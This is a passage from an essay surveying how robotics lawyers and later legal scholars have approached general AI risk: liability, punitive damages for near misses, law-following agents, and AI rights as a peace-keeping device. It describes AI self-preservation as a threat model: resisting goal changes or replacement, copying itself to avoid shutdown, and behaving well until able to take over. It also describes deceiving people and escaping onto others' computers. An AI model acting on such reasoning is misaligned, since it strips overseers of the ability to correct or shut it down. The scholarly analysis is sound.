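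Robotics lawyers had worked mainly on liability, while the AI risk community had worked mainly on making sure machines could be shut off. Asaro's paper connected the two problems on its second page and then returned to liability. He considered banning autonomous machines, which would sacrifice their benefits, and permitting them, which would leave some victims without compensation and might turn the public against the technology. He ended by calling for a new theory of agency and responsibility, but he did not propose a way to ensure that machines could still be shut off.

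By January 2015 the AI risk community had begun to read the robotics lawyers. That month Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark set out research priorities for making AI safe and beneficial, in a document accompanying an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. They cited Vladeck on driverless cars and mentioned Calo's proposal for a federal robotics commission. They also asked whether cyberlaw could handle legal questions about AI or whether those questions needed their own field, and cited Calo's article on cyberlaw, which was not yet in print.

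## What did lawyers carry over from robotics law when they took up general AI?

In January 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited Vladeck and Calo under short-term research, alongside questions about driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The three authors' long-term priorities, which included keeping control of a superintelligence, were tasks for computer scientists. That July, the Future of Life Institute shared about $7 million among 37 research projects. Asaro's study of liability was one of the few on law.

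Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, brought robotics law and general AI together in his 2016 article on regulating AI. He distinguished between losing local control of a system, when those legally responsible for it can no longer control it, and losing general control, when nobody can. Most robotics law had been about local control.

Scherer proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. It would have more influence over companies than Calo's commission, though it could not ban anything. Makers and sellers of a certified system would face limited liability, while those of an uncertified one would be strictly liable, each for the whole harm. Companies that expected lawsuits would therefore have a good reason to apply for certification, but a laboratory that never sold its most dangerous system would have less. No company could pay for the harm if humans lost all control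 of a system.

When the European Parliament took up the dangers of general AI, the remedies it proposed were still those of robotics law. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, warned in her 2016 draft report on robotics that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten people's ability to control it, and even their survival. The resolution that Parliament passed in February 2017 said only that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term. It became famous for suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might one day be "electronic persons", mainly so that somebody could be made to pay for the damage they did.

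### Calo's answer to Bostrom

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), Calo wrote about AI in general and listed the questions he thought governments should work on, including fairness, the use of force, safety, privacy and lost jobs. In the last few pages he explained why he did not think AI threatened human existence, and responded directly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had set human-level machines aside in his earlier article on cyberlaw.

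He began with two objections from AI researchers. They saw no path to a machine that could match people in every domain, since nothing in the field showed how to fully model even a lower mammal. They also saw no reason a superintelligence would want to dominate anyone unless somebody had programmed it to. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, expressed this second objection by saying that computers have no testosterone.

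Calo himself objected to Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys the Earth while mining for materials. He thought it unlikely that a machine would be both primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. He took more seriously the risk that criminals or terrorists would misuse AI, but thought few such attacks could end in extinction.

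In a footnote, Calo teased Bostrom, who had also argued that people may be living in a computer simulation run by their descendants. If AI kills everyone, there will be no descendants to run it, so he concluded that Bostrom must be wrong about something. The joke is a little unfair, because Bostrom's argument allows that civilisations may nearly always die out before they can run such simulations.

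Calo's best reason not to dwell on the danger was that policymakers who worried about the apocalypse might neglect the harm existing AI was already doing. He borrowed a phrase from the information scientist Solon Barocas, who feared an "AI Policy Winter". But Calo did not want everyone to ignore the subject. He had met established computer scientists who believed some version of the doomsday story, and he accepted that even a remote chance of it deserved some thought.

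Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, and LeCun's remark does not answer this. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, restate the point in terms of a company's incentives. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The first AI cannot achieve its own goals if it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist. The paper cites experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

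A machine can have a simple goal and still be highly intelligent. A chess program's only goal is to win at chess, and it beats every human player. Calo's objection works better against the idea of a machine that misunderstands its instructions, since a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would know that its owner did not want the Earth destroyed. But that knowledge would prevent the destruction only if the machine's goals included doing what its owner wanted.

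Calo had relied on expert opinion, but worry about an AI catastrophe is no longer confined to people outside the field. He wrote that predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people who had never worked in AI, though another of his footnotes named Stuart Russell as an exception. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers that year, the average estimate of the chance that loss of control would cause extinction or something similarly bad was about 19 per cent, according to Salib and Goldstein. However, a minority with very high estimates can raise an average, and LeCun still disagreed.

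The argument about attention is harder to judge, because nobody can say how much more legislators would have done about existing harms if they had never heard of Bostrom. No policy winter came, and legislators could evidently deal with both existing and catastrophic harms. The European Union's AI Act gives people rights over automated decisions about them, and California passed a law in 2025 about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

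### Where the new lawyers came from

Several of the lawyers who next wrote about general AI had come to it through the AI risk community rather than through We Robot. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, had worked mostly on climate policy. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he says he had known about AI risk for more than a decade but thought of it as a technical problem. He began to reconsider a year or two before the interview, and in the summer of 2023 he joined a fellowship of 15 to 20 researchers from different fields, where he was the only lawyer. His account supports one explanation for the earlier lack of contact, which is that even a law professor who agreed with the AI risk community stayed away because they saw the problem as technical.

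In 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, tried out his ideas on the community's forums in a series that begins with *Law-Following AI 1*. In 2025, he and three co-authors published them in a law review, where other lawyers would find them.

These newcomers had not spent years discussing robots with engineers, but they used many of the same legal tools as the robotics lawyers.

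### Suing over a disaster that nearly happened

Weil began with the problem of defendants who cannot pay. Robotics lawyers had known about it, but their solutions, such as joint liability and compulsory insurance, only increased the money available to victims. Weil estimates that insurance policies now cover at most about $10 billion. No fund would be large enough to cover a catastrophe that killed a million people, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

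Weil therefore wants courts to make companies pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. Courts can already award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's losses. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes awarding them in ordinary lawsuits when an accident shows that something far worse could have happened. For example, an AI system might break into a bank's computers and copy itself elsewhere to avoid being shut down, doing $5 million of damage before anyone stopped it. The company responsible for the system would pay the $5 million, plus a share of the harm that the catastrophe it risked would have caused.

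In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system with a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the first and about 8,000 from the second. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so the expected harm is roughly $81 billion. If the company could expect ten near misses, courts could make it pay that sum by awarding punitive damages of $8.1 billion for each, an amount an insurer might just be able to cover.

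The plan also breaks down when a near miss is unlikely. If there were only a one in ten chance of a single near miss, the award would have to be $810 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal on LessWrong, Weil agreed with a commenter that liability would be a weak deterrent against dangers that give no warning. One such danger is the possibility that had troubled Danaher, a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

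Companies might also remove the warnings without removing the danger. A company that found its new model deceiving people could cheaply train away the lie it had noticed, or it could spend months looking for the cause. Weil would concentrate punitive damages on accidents whose best remedies would also make a catastrophe less likely. Juries would have to estimate whether the remedies would have that effect, with help from opposing experts. Weil does not expect their estimates to be accurate, but he thinks the incentive will work as long as the errors are not all in one direction.

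The other half of Weil's plan is strict liability, which Vladeck had proposed for driverless cars. Vladeck wanted to compensate people like Mrs Arnold, who could not prove that anything was wrong with the car, whereas Weil wants companies to ask whether they should build a system at all. Negligence law rarely gives them reason to, because courts do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. Strict liability does, and it already applies to keeping tigers and blasting with dynamite. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil argues that the most advanced AI belongs in the same category.

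Judges could take that step themselves. Punitive damages would be harder to change, because they require malice or recklessness and no court has based them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. A statute could also require companies to buy insurance in proportion to what their models can do, so an insurer would have its own money at stake before anyone turned the system on.

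Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw a smaller role for tort law, which would fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He told AXRP that liability works even if the government doesn't know how to make AI safe, because it leaves companies to find out. That is an advantage while nobody knows what a good safety rule would require. But liability doesn't help with dangers that come without warning, so somebody would still have to regulate those in advance. It would also do little to restrain governments, which can refuse to let people sue them.

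### Intention without a mind

Robotics lawyers had tried to apply the law of agency to machines, though Vladeck thought this would fail for a machine like HAL. Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem took up agency law again in *Governing AI Agents*, when companies were starting to sell programs that could carry out long tasks on their own.

Kolt was more interested in how employers keep human agents honest than in who pays. Employers offer rewards, watch what the agent does and punish disloyalty. He doubted that these methods would work well on software that decides too quickly for anyone to follow and for reasons nobody can read. An estate agent who cheats a client risks losing a commission and a licence, but a program has neither to lose. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) follows Kolt in drawing on agency law for ideas about such problems, without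 assuming that all its rules should apply to machines.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay take up intention, which had worried Calo when he imagined a program that infers inside information without its owners' knowledge. They argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a farmer named Zehmer signed a contract to sell his land and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent.

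On this view, a court can treat a machine's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold a human or a company responsible for it. American statutes already do something similar for contracts. If a company sets up a program to make deals, its decision to use the program counts as the intention to make each deal, even if no employee reads it. For crimes, Gervais and Nay put more weight on recklessness. A court could then ask what risk Calo's traders took in running the program, as well as what they knew.

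Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on AI agents to find out how far their conduct could stray from human direction. One tested whether agents would keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures, and the other tested whether they would invent negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. In 2004, Chopra and White could only speculate about such agents, and their examples were shopping websites.

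Balkin is one of the few original robotics lawyers in this debate. In 2024 he and Ian Ayres described AI programs as risky agents that have no intentions, and suggested holding the people who use them to a standard of reasonable behavior. Gervais and Nay think they underestimate how often the law already assigns intentions to things without minds. In most cases the two approaches would hold the same company liable.

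Both approaches need a person or company that the law can reach. Gervais and Nay reject the European Parliament's electronic persons because attribution to humans serves the same purpose, and they are probably right about a chatbot or a trading program. If a program had escaped onto other people's computers and was earning its own money, though, a court could still hold the company that built it liable for damages, but the company could no longer carry out an order to switch the program off.

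### Machines that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents themselves to obey the law. They would impose legal duties on agents without giving them rights, and require companies to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their owners tell them to.

Their main worry is "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owners and see the law only as a source of risk. A capable henchman would avoid most crimes, since getting caught would hurt its owner, but would commit the ones it expected to get away with. Ordinary liability would therefore make henchmen more careful without stopping those crimes. Liability would do even less in government, where officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. Human officials may refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, and replacing them with henchmen would remove that protection.

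For high-stakes uses such as government, O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone who wants to use an AI agent to prove beforehand that it follows the law. This requirement is much closer to a licence than anything Calo wanted in 2014.

The idea was already present in robotics law. Chopra and White had written in 2011 of giving artificial agents "a strong motivation to obey the law", and O'Keefe and colleagues quote the phrase. The earlier lawyers had no machine that could read, so they mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Weng's legal machine language was one plan for doing so, and in 2014 Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero pointed out that rigid code is a bad fit for laws that need interpreting.

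The earlier proposals were stopped by rules like "drive with reasonable care," which are harder to write in code than a speed limit because nobody can list in advance everything a careful driver would notice. Current language models remove this obstacle because they can read the statute and the cases, apply them to a new situation with some reliability, and look up whether the law has changed.

It does not make the machine want to comply, as shown by the henchman, which understands the law perfectly well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already described the problem of giving a machine a dependable motive, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their proposal is a form of AI alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems do what people want. They contribute a target for alignment, which is existing law. Lawmakers have already written down a great many rules, and in a democracy those rules have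 a better claim to obedience than the values of a company's programmers.

When O'Keefe first posted the idea, a commenter on LessWrong objected that there was no need to make AI follow the law, since an AI that followed human preferences would obey any law that was obviously good. That is true if engineers can build such an AI and people agree about what they prefer. When people disagree, they have often settled the matter through law.

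O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that agents should obey every law, and they leave open which laws matter and how much legal risk an agent may take. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines whether it makes legal sense for an AI to have duties without being a legal person, and finds precedents for such a status, including one in Spain. The harder problem is that a machine could gain a great deal of power legally, for example by being the best investor in the world.

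### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein doubt that legal duties alone could restrain an AI that did not already want to obey. Solum had pointed out in 1992 that nobody can jail a program. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI with the wrong goals already expects its owner to switch it off or retrain it, so a court cannot threaten it with anything worse. They propose giving such AIs something a court could take away.

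They describe the situation as a game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. The numbers stand for how much each side gets of what it wants.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

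Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack even though peace is better for both than war. If humans are peaceful, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans.

Protecting the AI from deletion could help, but the result would be fragile. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it less harshly. Suppose humans then got 3,500 and an obedient AI got 1,500. Both would prefer this to their alternatives, since the AI would get 1,000 from a war and humans would get 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. They would be left with less than 3,000, so they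 would have no reason to keep the arrangement. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise that required humans to give up so much.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. Humans might, for example, trade computing power for a cancer drug. If trade brought each side another 500 a year, peace would be worth 5,500 to each after five years, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Courts could also deter an AI that owned property by fining it.

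Even then, peace is only one possible outcome. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, so each side has to trust the other to see the advantage of peace. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights by law would help show that humans meant to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein also say which rights they would refuse, giving the kind of connected answer that Calo had said was missing. Calo's Copy or Vote Paradox began with a machine that claimed a right to reproduce under *Skinner v. Oklahoma*. Salib and Goldstein cite the same case but would deny machines that right, because copies could quickly outnumber people. They would also deny AIs rights to privacy and to improve themselves. They are undecided about whether AIs should vote, but point out that immigrants and foreign companies can own property securely without being able to vote.

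Solum and Boyle had to consider whether a machine was conscious because they were asking whether it deserved rights, whereas Salib and Goldstein need to know only how it behaves. Hubbard came closer to Salib and Goldstein's position in 2011, when he recommended recognising machines' rights and seeking peaceful coexistence. He did not explain why a stronger machine would keep the peace, but Salib and Goldstein use their model to offer a reason.

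An AI that could win a war with almost no losses, and do every job better and more cheaply than people, would have little reason not to attack. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to last longer than this suggests, because even a machine that was better at everything might pay people to look after its servers while it did more valuable work. But people would also need to earn enough to live on, and Britain's working horses were replaced when their work no longer covered their keep.

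An AI that expected to become that strong might trade peacefully and save its money until then. Salib and Goldstein would let it keep its rights only as long as it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous. Someone would have to monitor how it used that wealth, and monitoring would be most necessary when the AI was most able to evade it.

O'Keefe proposes duties without rights, which are enough if designers can build a machine whose goals include obedience. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for cases where designers can't.

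### We Robot today, and the remaining sceptics

We Robot has kept closer to its original subjects. In her notes on the conferences since 2015, the journalist Wendy Grossman mentions a robot dog that begs its owner for a better subscription, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, and delivery drones that were hardly an improvement on cyclists. She also mentions the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's name for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. She doesn't mention general AI, but she wrote only a line or two on each year and could easily have left out a paper.

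In *Catoptromancy*, Grossman describes the workshop day of the 2025 meeting in Windsor, Ontario. Jason Millar, who had written with Kerr about expert robots in 2012, and the roboticist AJung Moon had six people act as a robot. One was the brain, and the others were sensors that could detect only what was within reach of their fingertips. They had trouble finding a purple shirt. Moon also told the audience about a robot that kept missing a croissant by 30 centimetres because its sensor was too slow.

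Like the lessons Smart taught in 2012, these are useful for anyone drafting a law on delivery robots, but they reveal little about software that doesn't have to handle physical objects. The day ended with a panel that attacked the big AI companies over "technofascism" and extractive capitalism, so the lawyers were hardly complacent about AI, but they feared the people who own it rather than the technology itself.

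Lawyers interested in more capable machines now hold their own meetings. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields spent three days in August 2025 discussing O'Keefe's proposal. Froomkin had wanted the same mix of disciplines at We Robot.

Some scholars still think the concern is misplaced. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, has argued that people who fear general AI mistake programs for beings with wills of their own, and assume that intelligence brings unlimited power. His first point resembles the android fallacy and has the same weakness, because a program can pursue a goal its owner regrets without having a will in any deeper sense. His second point is better, because a clever program still needs electricity, computers and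 people willing to do things for it, and the law can intervene in its access to each. But a program with money can pay for all of them, so Mueller's argument is also a reason to be careful about letting AIs own property.
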